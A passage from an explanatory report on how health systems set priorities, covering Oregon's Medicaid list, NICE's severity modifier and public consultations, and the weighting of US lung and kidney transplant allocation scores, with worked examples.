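The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person at risk of needing it, and how essential it was to basic care. They compared and discussed their scores, revised them, and then moved some categories by agreement. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that make little or no difference to quality of life last. Within each category the commission ranked treatments by net benefit, which still drew on the telephone survey. Finally, it went through the list line by line and moved any treatment whose position looked wrong.

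In May 1991 the commission sent the legislature a new list of 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587. Staff thought the final review had moved about a quarter of the lines. OTA compared the list before and after the review and found that 53% of lines had moved at least 25 places and 24% at least 100. It concluded that the survey-based measure of benefit had "surprisingly little effect" on the final order, and that the commissioners' judgements had mattered most. Those judgements were meant to reflect the community meetings, but no one outside the commission could check how closely they did.

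### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way. On 3 August 1992 the US Department of Health and Human Services refused, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had come into force the month before. In its letter, which is among Terdal's documents, the department objected that the list rested substantially on the premise that a disabled person's life was worth less than another person's.

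The survey's deductions show how that could happen. A treatment that saved a patient's life but left him using a wheelchair scored 0.627 for each year he lived, while one that restored another patient to full health scored 1. Most of the people whose answers set the deduction had also never used a wheelchair. Studies had found that people without a disability systematically underrate the quality of life of people who have one, and the commission acknowledged in its report that respondents who had experienced a problem thought it less severe.

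Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had a limited effect, but the department pointed to the state's own analysis, in which replacing every survey value with 0.5 moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places and one by 161. The department also objected to some of the commissioners' manual adjustments because the commissioners had given weight to patients' "ability to function". It singled out liver transplants, which the state would have covered for most patients with cirrhosis (line 366) but not for those with alcoholic cirrhosis (line 690).

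Bodenheimer calls the grounds for refusal "somewhat questionable", and reports that some in Oregon suspected President George H. W. Bush, who was running for re-election, feared being called the rationing president. Robert Kaplan, who developed the quality-of-life scale that Oregon adapted, objected to the refusal on more substantial grounds. A large deduction for using a wheelchair counts against disabled people when their lives are at stake, but in favour of any treatment that would help them walk. If quality-of-life values are left out, a treatment that eases a disability without curing it gets no credit for the improvement.

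The commission removed the survey data and ranked treatments again, mainly by how they changed the chance of death or disability. About 85% of the items stayed close to their earlier positions. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began in February 1994. DiPrete and Coffman write that the commissioners' subjective judgement became more important after the refusal, because the government had ruled out most measures of health outcomes. That probably explains why the ranking changed so little. The values found in the survey could still influence the ranking through the commissioners' opinions, where a lawyer would find them much harder to detect.

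In 2006 the commission went back to a formula, this time one that included the importance of the condition. Each category has a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care. The commission multiplies this weight by scores for the harm the condition does, the effectiveness of the treatment and the need for medical services. It uses cost only to break ties.

### NICE's severity modifier

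NICE also had to reconcile judging treatments by cost per QALY with the feeling that some patients should come first. In 2005 local health managers in Stoke refused to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin for a patient, then reversed the decision after the health secretary questioned it and pressure mounted. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* argues that cases like this led NICE to introduce its end-of-life rule in 2009. The rule favoured life-extending drugs for patients who had less than 24 months to live on standard care. It raised the limit from the usual £30,000 per QALY to about £50,000, so a QALY could count for up to about 1.7 times its normal value.

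When NICE reviewed its methods, it found limited evidence that the public puts a special value on extending life at its end, and stronger evidence of support for treating severe illness in general. In January 2022 it replaced the rule with the severity modifier, which defines severity by how much health patients lose to their condition. NICE measures the loss in two ways. The absolute shortfall is the number of future QALYs that patients lose because of the condition, and the proportional shortfall is the share that they lose. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) gives the cut-offs from its manual:

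| QALY weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 QALYs |

NICE applies whichever measure gives the higher weight. Suppose a young patient would have 22 QALYs ahead without the disease and has 3 with it. The loss is 19 QALYs, or 86%, so the absolute measure gives a weight of 1.7 and the proportional measure gives 1.2. An old patient who would have had 5 QALYs and now has 0.5 loses only 4.5, but that is 90%, so the proportional measure gives a weight of 1.2. If NICE used only the absolute measure, old people would hardly ever qualify for extra weight.

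The weight multiplies the QALYs gained, so it divides the cost per QALY. A cost of £40,000 per QALY falls to about £33,300 at a weight of 1.2 and £23,500 at 1.7. Under the old limit of £30,000, a treatment at that cost would have needed the weight of 1.7, but since the range rose in April 2026, 1.2 is enough.

NICE chose the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 to avoid raising NHS spending, not by asking people what they value. It needs the health department's agreement to change its methods in a way that raises spending, so it took the extra weight it had been giving to end-of-life drugs and spread it over more conditions. Past decisions would have had an average weight of 1.119 under the new scheme. The 91 decisions made under it up to July 2024 averaged 1.125, with 59 at a weight of 1, 22 at 1.2 and ten at 1.7. NICE's board was satisfied with that and left the modifier unchanged. The calculation shows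 that the modifier costs about what NICE intended, but it can't show whether 1.7 is the right weight for a severe illness or whether 0.95 is the right threshold for applying it.

### A dialogue and a survey on severity

Two recent studies asked the public about giving priority by disease severity. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation, surveyed people in England and Wales and reported the results in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*. A journal article with the same title followed in June 2026. NICE knew of the survey from an earlier report and thought it did not explain enough of the reasons behind its numbers. This was partly why NICE commissioned a NICE Listens dialogue on the subject in 2025.

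| | NICE dialogue | OHE survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 recruited from varied backgrounds, 23 of whom finished | 990 complete responses from a sample representative by age and sex |
| Method | Four workshops, ten hours in total, July to September 2025 | Questionnaire with trade-offs between groups of patients |
| Funder | NICE | Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry |
| Where extra weight should start | No agreement | At a proportional shortfall of about 50% |
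| How much extra weight | No agreement | Rising to about 1.7 at a shortfall of 65%, then level |

OHE used the person trade-off, the kind of question Oregon's survey had lacked. Respondents compare a benefit to severely ill people with the same benefit to less ill people. If someone thinks helping 100 severely ill people is as good as helping 170 less ill people, the implied weight is 1.7. The median weight rose quickly even at moderate severity. When OHE asked separately where "severe" and "very severe" begin, respondents set the thresholds at losses of about 50% and 65% of future health, compared with NICE's 85% and 95%.

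The research company The Social Agency ran the dialogue, and participants could earn up to £375 each. They questioned four experts with differing views of the modifier, met two members of a NICE committee, and acted as a committee themselves. Many accepted from the start that severe conditions deserved extra weight. They then learned that a recommendation from NICE brings the NHS no extra money, so paying for a new drug displaces other care. Very few had known this, and it changed their views considerably. Many came to think that NICE should use the modifier infrequently, for highly effective treatments. Most opposed extra weight for drugs that briefly prolong the lives of older people already close to death, and many thought palliative care was more important for these patients. Participants found the cut-offs and weights arbitrary, and some asked why NICE did not use a sliding scale.

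### Why the two studies point to different rules

Both groups favoured priority for severe illness, and both wanted it to cover more kinds of condition than it does now. They differed on how freely NICE should grant it, partly because they were answering different questions. OHE's respondents weighed severe against milder illness, assuming the benefit was the same size. The dialogue's participants could consider whatever they thought relevant, and often decided that a treatment's effectiveness or the patients' age mattered more than severity.

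They also knew more about who would lose out. In a person trade-off, someone who favours the severely ill gives up benefits for others, but the question need not mention the unidentified patients elsewhere in the NHS who lose care when a drug is approved. An Australian survey of 3,080 adults, *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines*, found less concern about such losses than about ensuring that patients who are expensive to treat get their share. The dialogue suggests that people give these losses more weight once somebody explains them.

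The greatest difficulty in turning OHE's numbers into a rule is that the average treatment NICE assesses would come close to the top weight. In the 91 decisions that NICE reviewed, the average proportional shortfall was 0.64, just below the point where OHE's respondents thought "very severe" began. A premium that most treatments receive hardly gives priority to anyone, and works much like a higher cost limit for all new drugs. Respondents had said how much more it matters to treat severe illness than mild illness, not how much more the NHS should spend on new drugs. To use their ratios without raising spending, NICE would have to lower the weight of a QALY for milder conditions to below 1. The same problem came up in the dialogue, where some participants saw that 35% of decisions had used the modifier and proposed raising the normal limit instead, although that would displace more of the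 care they wanted to protect.

Each funder also had an interest in the answer. Drug companies would gain from lower cut-offs, because NICE could then accept higher prices. NICE has to keep the modifier from raising costs, and it set the dialogue's objectives, commented on the materials and had staff present to answer technical questions. This doesn't show that either result is wrong. OHE's summary for the industry association suggests that NICE needs to reassess its criteria, while the journal article more cautiously calls for further research to confirm the findings. The article also warns that the results for absolute shortfall are not directly comparable with NICE's cut-offs, because NICE discounts future health and the survey did not.

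Like the Citizens Council's members, the dialogue's participants depended heavily on the people who taught them, and this would be true whoever funded it. One participant complained that organisers had left out so much to simplify the subject that any answer would need the qualification "based on what we've been told". Most participants opposed giving extra weight to conditions that affect disadvantaged groups, but a few younger participants from ethnic minorities strongly supported it. The dialogue had too few participants to show how common either view is.

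NICE has planned further research on how much extra weight the public would give to severe illness. In September 2024, it intended to invite bids that December and expected results about two years after fieldwork began, so they are unlikely to arrive before 2027.

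## Turning values into weights

NICE chose its severity weights to fit a budget, whereas the OPTN began rewriting its rule for allocating donated lungs by asking people how much each consideration should count. The resulting composite allocation score (CAS) has been used to rank US lung transplant candidates since 9 March 2023. The committee that built it documented in unusual detail how it chose the weights.

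### Thirty-six categories

Before 2005, US lung candidates moved up the list mainly by waiting. The OPTN then introduced the lung allocation score (LAS), which uses two predictions: how many days of the next year a patient would live without a transplant (W), and how many days of the first year after a transplant the patient would live (P). A handout from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024) gives a formula that simplifies to:

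LAS = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) ÷ 1,095

The other constants only make the score run from 0 to 100, but the 2 is a value judgement. It means that one day less of expected survival without a transplant raises the score as much as two more days with one. A patient expected to live 100 days without a transplant and 330 with one scores 79, while a patient expected to live 340 and 350 days scores 37. Dale and colleagues cite a study in which the number of people on the waiting list fell by 54% and waiting-list mortality by 31% between 2004 and 2007.

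However, a high score helped a patient only within a category. From November 2017, the first offers went to candidates within 250 nautical miles (463 km) of the donor's hospital, with further rings beyond that circle, according to *Changes in Lung Allocation*, slides by the lung committee's chair (Lease, 2021). Rings, age groups and blood types together made 36 categories, and the system went through everyone in one category before starting the next. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing on which the OPTN's board based its vote, gives an example in which a candidate 249 nautical miles away with the donor's blood type came ahead of a far sicker one at 251 nautical miles whose blood type was merely compatible.

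In December 2018 the board decided to replace such borders for every organ with continuous distribution, a single score in which each consideration earns points and none has absolute priority. Lungs went first because the LAS already had formulas for urgency and for survival after transplant. Without the borders, though, the committee had to decide how many miles a given amount of urgency could offset.

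### Comparing considerations in pairs

The committee started with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed for turning judgements into numbers. Participants compare two considerations at a time and state which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9, so they never have to name a weight.

Suppose a participant compares urgency, outcome and proximity. She judges urgency to be twice as important as outcome and six times as important as proximity, and outcome to be four times as important as proximity. Her answers go into a matrix in which each entry shows how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's. The reverse of each comparison gets the reciprocal, so the entry for outcome against urgency is 1/2.

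| | Urgency | Outcome | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Outcome | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Proximity | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Column total | 1.67 | 3.25 | 11 |

The next step is to divide each entry by its column total and average the results along each row:

- Urgency: (0.600 + 0.615 + 0.545) ÷ 3 = 0.59
- Outcome: (0.300 + 0.308 + 0.364) ÷ 3 = 0.32
- Proximity: (0.100 + 0.077 + 0.091) ÷ 3 = 0.09

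These are her weights. Saaty's full method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector instead of averages, but here it gives the same figures to two decimal places.

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency matters twice as much as outcome, and outcome four times as much as proximity, then urgency should matter eight times as much as proximity, but she said six. To measure the mismatch, the method multiplies each row of the matrix by the weights, adds up the results and divides the sum by that row's weight. Consistent answers to three comparisons would give 3 for every row, and hers average 3.009. The consistency index is (3.009 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1), or about 0.0046. Dividing that by 0.58, the average index for matrices of this size filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.01. By convention, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable. If she had instead rated proximity six times as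 important as urgency, her answers would have been circular and the ratio would have been about 1.6.

The check finds contradictions but not misunderstandings. Someone who thinks "outcome" means ten-year survival, when the organisers mean one-year survival, can still get a perfect ratio. Something like this seems to have happened in the OPTN's exercise.

### The public exercise

Between August and October 2020, the OPTN invited anyone to compare six considerations: medical urgency, survival after transplant, biology that makes a match hard to find, being under 18, having donated an organ, and placement efficiency, which mostly means a short distance between hospitals. It advertised the exercise through its website, regional meetings, professional societies and patient groups, and 196 people took part.

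The participants were unrepresentative of the country, and even of lung patients. OPTN (2020) minutes from 15 October record that 44% worked in transplant hospitals and only 5% described themselves as general public or "other". Of the 57 people in the patient group, about ten were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, DC, because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff from UNOS, which ran the OPTN, replied that informed participants mattered more than a large sample. That is a fair defence of an exercise meant to gather reasons, but it doesn't justify treating the resulting percentages as the public's view.

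Most groups put children and survival after transplant near the top, and distance and past donors near the bottom. Staff of the organisations that recover organs instead ranked past donors first and biology last, and gave efficiency more importance than other groups did. The minutes suggest that this reflects their work, since kidney policy already gives past donors priority and testing for hard-to-match patients can involve sending samples across the country.

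The committee also did the exercise, and it gave urgency more weight than the participants did. When only urgency and outcome are compared, the LAS put two thirds of the weight on urgency and the committee put about three quarters. Several groups of participants split the weight about equally, and none gave outcome less than 44%. But the question defined outcome as one-year survival, and many participants wrote comments about living much longer than that. Committee members said they had kept to the one-year definition and would have answered differently about long-term survival, so much of the apparent disagreement may have come from the wording.

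UNOS staff then converted the weights into exchange rates, the amount of one thing that makes up for a given amount of another. OPTN (2020) minutes from 21 October give these for distance, and the earlier minutes supply the weights:

| | Old rule | Public exercise | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nautical miles equal to one day less of life on the waiting list | 1.2 | 27.2 | 47 |
| Nautical miles equal to one day more of life after transplant | 0.6 | 29.5 | 16.9 |
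| Weight on placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Weight on the candidate's age | 4% | 22% | 26% |

One member found the distances unsettling and said people would have answered differently if the original questions had included numbers. Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between detailed cases, but thought it worked less well with patients. Even with the simpler exercise, some patients told a member that they had felt as if they were playing God.

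The committee discussed the pairs one by one, heard arguments on each side, and repeated the exercise on 23 October. Members had worried that small hospitals could not afford to fly for more organs, yet their weight on efficiency fell to 6%. Some had tried to weight urgency and outcome equally, but the result favoured urgency by 2.2 to 1. Staff explained, according to the OPTN (2020) minutes of that meeting, that AHP uses all the comparisons at once, so a person's answers about other pairs can shift the balance between these two. The participant in the worked example said 2, but her weights came out at about 1.8 to 1. With efficiency at 6%, a difference of 15 LAS points would be enough to send a lung across the country, and staff were not sure that the committee wanted that.

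These members knew the subject. They ran lung programmes, had spent two meetings on it and could see the consequences on a screen. They still had trouble because "how much more important is urgency than distance?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how much urgency and how much distance.

### Weights hidden in the old rule

Nobody had ever voted to give distance 81% of the weight. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, inferred the figure from the old rule's results. Economists use revealed-preference analysis to work out what people value from what they choose. Here the researchers applied it to a computer program. They took the 6,466 ranked lists that the OPTN's system had produced for adult donors in 2018, with about 400 candidates on each, and looked for the points formula that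 came closest to reproducing the order:

score = 0.040 × LAS − 0.007 × distance ± 1.008 for blood type − 1.601 if under 12

Candidates with the donor's exact blood type gain 1.008 points and others lose the same amount. Children under 12 lose points because the old rule put them behind older candidates for adult lungs. The researchers compared the four considerations by how much each could change a score. Distance could change it by 30.9 points, since the most distant candidate was 4,415 nautical miles away. The LAS could change it by 3.8 points, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. Distance made up 81% of the four ranges combined.

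The 81% weight for distance is a less solid baseline than it looks, because it depends on the longest distance in the data. Transplant teams most often limit lung offers to 1,500 nautical miles, according to OPTN (2020) minutes from 12 November. If the range stopped there, the same formula would give distance a weight of 58%, still the largest, but would rank every candidate within that range exactly as before.

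The formula also could not copy the old rule exactly. It was designed to preserve the old priorities, and the two rankings correlated at above 0.9, but it would still have sent some lungs to different people. Suppose one candidate is 200 nautical miles away with an LAS of 50, another is 251 nautical miles away with an LAS of 90, and both share the donor's blood type. The old rule put the first candidate ahead. The formula puts the second well ahead, by 2.85 to 1.61, because a sum of points cannot reproduce a strict distance cutoff.

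### Working backwards from results

Revealed preference showed the committee its starting point, but the committee also needed to know how new weights would affect patients. Committees usually picked some weights, waited for a simulation and tried again if they disliked the results. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UNOS reversed this process, so that members could name the results they wanted and a program would find the weights.

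The team generated many random sets of six weights and ran each through a simulator that replays real donors and candidates from 2009 to 2011. It then fitted a simple formula to each result. Deaths, for example, became a constant plus a multiple of each weight. These formulas are only approximations, but a computer can solve them in seconds, whereas the simulator is slow. The program could then look for the weights that minimised deaths while meeting conditions such as these:

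- gaps in transplant rates between age groups, sexes, heights and blood types no larger than under the old rule
- a median distance of at most 167 nautical miles
- a transplant rate for young children no lower than under the old rule

In one demonstration, the program minimised total deaths while capping the median distance at 200 nautical miles and protecting young children's transplant rate. Simulated deaths fell from 1,077 to 932. The team also found weights that kept the old median distance and still prevented more than 100 waiting-list deaths a year. If the simulator is right, people can prefer those weights to the old rule without first settling on a theory of fairness.

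Further gains did involve a trade-off. As the team gradually relaxed the distance limit, deaths kept falling, but more and more slowly. With an efficiency weight below about 10%, lungs travelled further but saved few extra lives, while above that level deaths rose quickly. The committee chose 10%. It used a similar analysis of 10,000 random sets of weights to keep blood type at 5%. A higher weight helped candidates with type O blood but disadvantaged everyone else, and it widened the gaps between blood groups.

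A bend in a curve is a natural place to stop, but how many miles a life is worth is still a value judgement. The conditions were value judgements too, because requiring that no gap grow means accepting the old rule's inequalities as a baseline.

One member of the team, Dimitris Bertsimas, had also led the work on the machine-learning alternative to MELD that the OPTN passed over because outsiders could not easily check it. The lung project used machine learning to help the committee choose the weights, but it avoided that objection because patients are still ranked by a sum that a hospital can calculate itself.

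### From the answers to the final weights

The committee sent two rounds of proposed weights to the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which runs the OPTN's simulations. The first round included deliberately extreme sets, one with 40% on efficiency and another with 40% on biology. During that round, the committee changed the outcome measure from one-year to five-year survival after transplant. About 90% of recipients survive the first year, so one-year survival hardly distinguished between candidates, and people in the public exercise had asked for a longer time frame. The five-year prediction is weak, with a c-statistic of 0.593, but the one-year prediction was only slightly better, at 0.606.

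The second round compared six sets. Four of them show the main choices:

| Efficiency weight | Urgency to outcome | Waiting-list deaths | Median distance (nautical miles) | Lungs likely to travel by air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | – | 435 | 195 | 81% |
| 10% | 1:1 | 260 | 353 | 79% |
| 20% | 1:1 | 280 | 236 | 69% |
| 10% | 2:1 | 231 | 345 | 78% |
| 20% | 2:1 | 247 | 245 | 71% |

The committee chose 10% for efficiency and equal weights for urgency and outcome. In the simulation, this choice led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list than keeping the 2:1 ratio, while the share of recipients who died within two years of transplant was 23.4% instead of 23.7%. That looks like a poor trade-off, although a two-year figure misses any gains in years three to five, which the new measure was meant to capture. Members also considered the public exercise, in which no group had supported the old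 ratio, and some wanted to avoid transplants that would do little good.

| Consideration | Committee's answers, October 2020 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival (urgency) | 29 | 25 |
| Post-transplant outcome | 13 | 25 |
| Candidate biology | 17 | 15 |
| Patient access: under 18 | 31 | 20 |
| Patient access: past living donor | 4 | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | 6 | 10 |

Blood type, height and sensitisation (having antibodies that would attack many donors' organs) share the weight for biology equally. The weights for the two kinds of patient access add up to 25.

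The children's points rest partly on the "fair innings" argument that people who have lived fewer years have a stronger claim to more. US law also requires the OPTN to address children's particular needs. Most of NICE's Citizens Council rejected a similar argument to fair innings in 2003, but the US committee readily accepted the fair innings argument. Of the 15 committee members polled, 13 ranked being under 18 above medical urgency, but one member struggled to justify preferring a 17-year-old to a 19-year-old who was close to death.

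Past donors ended up with five points, although ten members had voted in October 2020 to drop their priority altogether. One member asked why donating an organ should count for more than adopting a child or any other generous act. Rewarding generosity comes close to judging patients by social worth, which the OPTN rules out, and the law allows only "medical criteria". Miller and Alcorn answer that living donors were patients who had an operation, so having donated is a medical fact in a way that giving money is not. That argument may satisfy the law, but their ethical reasons are to make up for what donors lost and to protect patients, and neither depends on how sick the donor is now.

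The public exercise therefore influenced the rule but did not determine it. Its clearest effects were the larger weight on outcome and the longer period over which the score measures outcome. The committee kept efficiency close to the participants' 10%, but only after the optimisation supported the same figure. The OPTN used AHP again for kidneys in 2022, with 431 participants.

### Why a weight means nothing without its scale

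Changing a rating scale can reverse a ranking while every weight stays the same.

The lung score gives up to 25 points for urgency. The committee chose a curve that gives few points to people expected to survive most of the next year and many to those expected to survive only days, instead of adding the same amount for each day less of expected survival. Miller and Alcorn defend the curve as fair because one day's wait uses up a quarter of the remaining chances of an offer for someone who can wait only four days, but 1% for someone who can wait 100.

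Two hypothetical adults, A and B, differ only in urgency and outcome. Without a transplant, A would live 247 days of the next year and B would live 325. In the first five years after a transplant, A would live 1,200 days and B would live 1,450. The outcome scale is linear, so A gets 16.4 points and B gets 19.9.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome points | 16.4 | 19.9 |
| Urgency points on a straight line | 8.1 | 2.7 |
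| Total | 24.5 | 22.6 |
| Urgency points on the committee's curve | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Total | 18.3 | 20.3 |

A gets the first offer on the straight line and B gets it on the curve. Both versions give urgency a weight of 25.

The equal weights for urgency and outcome are misleading for the same reason. The urgency scale spreads 25 points over one year, and the outcome scale spreads 25 over five. On average, a day of expected survival on the waiting list moves the score five times as much as a day after transplant, compared with twice as much under the LAS. The current ratio is about 1.4 for candidates like A and B, who are on the flat part of the curve, and far higher for someone with a week to live. Outcome can still influence the order more than it used to, because candidates differ much more in expected survival over five years than over one.

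No candidate can get all five points for blood type because of how the scale is shaped. All three biology scales use the same steep curve, which gives the most points to people who can accept almost no donors. Sensitised patients can be that hard to match, but candidates with type O blood, the hardest blood type to match, can still accept about half of donors, so they get less than half of the points. Members foresaw this problem and voted 13 to 1 in October 2020 to put blood type on a separate scale from sensitisation, but in November they agreed to keep a common scale for the first simulations. Staff had argued that all three features measure the same thing, the share of donors a patient can accept (OPTN, 2020, minutes from 19 November). The common scale is consistent, but it left blood type with much less influence than its 5% weight suggests.

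The age scale has a hard cutoff, although the score was designed to remove them. A candidate who joins the list the day before turning 18 gets 20 points, a fifth of the total, and one who joins two days later gets none. Some public commenters asked for a gradual one. The committee declined, partly because a sliding scale would have needed medical evidence linking points to age, and partly because the height scale already helps small children.

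The public exercise covered only the weights. Committee members settled the first version of the scales in informal polls, some of them close. For urgency, five favoured a shallow curve and four a steep one, so staff offered to draw something in between. For distance, they voted seven to six against a bonus for candidates in the donor's own hospital. People could comment on the scales when the OPTN published the full draft in 2021, but it is harder to form an opinion about a curve than about a percentage.

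### Early results

The simulation predicted that waiting-list deaths would fall by about 40%. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early national and multicentre studies, reports fewer waiting-list deaths and higher transplant rates under the new score, with no drop in short-term survival after transplant. Access appears to have improved for women, short candidates and some sensitised patients.

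Transplant rates rose, although the simulation had predicted a fall from 1.77 to 1.60 transplants per patient-year of waiting, with the same number of transplants but longer waits for less urgent patients. The simulation assumed that transplant teams would accept offers much as they did before, but teams may have changed their habits. More usable lungs may also have become available. Comparisons of the years before and after March 2023 cannot easily separate such changes from the effect of the score. The fall in deaths is therefore encouraging evidence for the new weights, but some of it might have happened without them.

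However, the review finds that candidates with type O blood and highly sensitised candidates are still at a disadvantage, as are patients at hospitals that turn down many offers. The steep biology curve is one likely reason for the type O disadvantage. Lungs also travel further, as the simulation predicted. More of them now go to patients out of sequence, which HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives as the reason for raising the efficiency weight from 10% to 15%.

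## Testing a draft rule and bargaining over it

Simulation was part of a much longer public argument over kidneys before it helped the lung committee choose its weights. Between 2004 and 2012, the OPTN's kidney committee reviewed more than 50 simulation runs, presented several drafts to the public and dropped two main ideas before reaching a compromise. The resulting Kidney Allocation System took effect on 4 December 2014.

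David Robinson, who studies how institutions use software to make decisions about people, has told the history of this case in a talk, Data & Society's *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild*, and a book, *Voices in the Code*. He learned of it from two law students who thought they had found an algorithm that officials governed relatively well. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), his research drew on policy documents, medical papers and interviews with ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee. People who ran a process may remember it favorably, but outsiders can check much of this history against the drafts and forecasts the OPTN published.

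### The old kidney rule

Under the old rule, adults moved up the kidney list mainly by waiting. The OPTN originally gave most of the priority to close tissue matches, but better anti-rejection drugs made those less necessary. As the OPTN reduced the points for matching, waiting time came to dominate, though nobody had intended that. Kidneys likely to last a long time often went to people who would die much sooner, while some young patients got short-lived kidneys and later needed another. According to the OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), transplanted kidneys were most often lost because the patient died while the kidney still worked.

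The committee considered and rejected the goal used in liver policy, preventing deaths on the waiting list. Dialysis can keep kidney patients alive for years, so a rule that put the sickest first would have made people who could benefit greatly from a transplant wait until they became sick enough to qualify. In 2004 the OPTN's board asked for a study of a different goal, the extra years of life that a transplant gives each patient.

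### How the simulations worked

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which is separate from the organisation that runs the allocation system, ran the simulations. Its program takes the candidates who were on the list or joined it during a past year, and the donated kidneys. For each kidney, it ranks the candidates under the proposed rule and works down the list, estimating from transplant teams' past behaviour whether the team would accept the offer. Statistical models then estimate how long recipients and their kidneys would survive. For the final proposal, each run covered 122,669 candidates and about 11,500 transplants, and the registry repeated each version ten times to allow for chance.

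The registry also ran the existing rule through the program, and the results came close to what had happened in 2010. With that as a baseline, the committee could add changes in stages. The OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, published in 2012, reports that a first group of smaller changes slightly reduced recipients' median survival, from 11.82 years to 11.72. A second group, which included matching long-lasting kidneys to long-lived patients, raised it to 12.63. The smaller changes therefore needed a justification other than longer survival, such as fairer access for people with a rare blood type.

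The OPTN published forecasts by age, race, blood type and other characteristics, so people could see how a draft rule would probably affect patients like them. Answers to the committee's questions took months to arrive. *Final Analyses for Data Requests from the OPTN Kidney Transplantation Committee Meeting* (Wolfe, Leichtman and colleagues, 2010) answered questions from an August 2009 meeting and reached the committee the following January.

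### Ranking by life years

In February 2007 the committee presented its first idea at a public forum in Dallas, which was to rank candidates for most kidneys by life years from transplant (LYFT). LYFT is the difference between how long a patient would probably live with that kidney and how long they would probably live on dialysis. A 55-year-old with diabetes might live 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 years without one, a difference of 3.6 years. The committee also counted each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life on dialysis. The calculation used 17 facts about the patient and the donor, including the patient's body mass index and the donor's cause of death.

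Ranking by LYFT gained the most life years of the rules the committee had simulated by 2008, but it would have greatly reduced transplants for older people. The committee's chair later compared the drafts in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, 2013) and put the gain at 25,794 life years. Only 29% of transplants would have gone to people over 50. That age group made up more than 60% of the waiting list, according to the OPTN's *Kidney Proposal FAQ*.

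In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says some doctors liked the idea of ranking patients by how much they would benefit because it treated every year of life as equally valuable. People who came to the public meetings thought it unfair to shut out so many older patients. Robinson also describes an objection about race. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of worse access to medical care, and the ranking could penalise Black patients a second time for that lack of care.

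Patients wanted their chances to improve as they waited. Some told the committee that people with low scores might otherwise lose hope and even stop dialysis. Transplant centres complained that a patient's place on the list could change greatly from one donor to the next, so they could not predict who would get an offer soon and therefore need up-to-date medical tests.

The committee responded in 2008 with a score that mixed LYFT with time on dialysis:

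score = 0.8 × (1 − Q) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × Q) × years on dialysis + 4 × S

Q is the quality of the kidney, from 0 for the longest-lasting to 1 for the shortest-lasting. S is the patient's sensitisation, as the share of donors it rules out. The better the kidney, the more LYFT counts. Suppose neither of two patients is sensitised. A would gain ten years from a transplant and has spent one year on dialysis, while B would gain four and has spent six. Holding LYFT fixed for simplicity, their scores are:

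| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting kidney (Q = 0.1) | 7.2 + 0.28 = 7.48 | 2.88 + 1.68 = 4.56 |
| Short-lasting kidney (Q = 0.8) | 1.6 + 0.84 = 2.44 | 0.64 + 5.04 = 5.68 |

A gets the first offer of the good kidney, and B gets the first offer of the other. The committee capped LYFT at 80% of the mix, even for the best kidneys, because it feared that patients who could get a kidney immediately would stop looking for a living donor. It had seen living donations to children fall after an earlier policy gave children priority. It simulated the cap and found that few life years would be lost.

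The forecast for this draft showed a large shift between age groups:

| Share of transplants | Existing rule | 2008 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| Aged 65 and over | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| African American | 32.5% | 37.7% |

The projected increase for racial minorities was the largest of any system the committee had considered, and the OPTN cited it as a deciding reason for choosing this version. The increase was probably because the draft counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps patients whose doctors refer them late. The old rule counted it from the day a patient joined the list. The objection to LYFT about race therefore applied much less to the mixed score, but the objection about age remained.

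In January 2009 the committee held another forum, in St Louis, with four professional bodies and three patient groups or kidney charities. Participants still found the system too complicated, and some suggested a simpler idea.

### Matching by age

The committee's next draft, a concept document released in February 2011, proposed that the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of candidates likely to live longest. The other kidneys would go first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age, so a kidney from a 45-year-old would go to someone aged 30 to 60 if possible.

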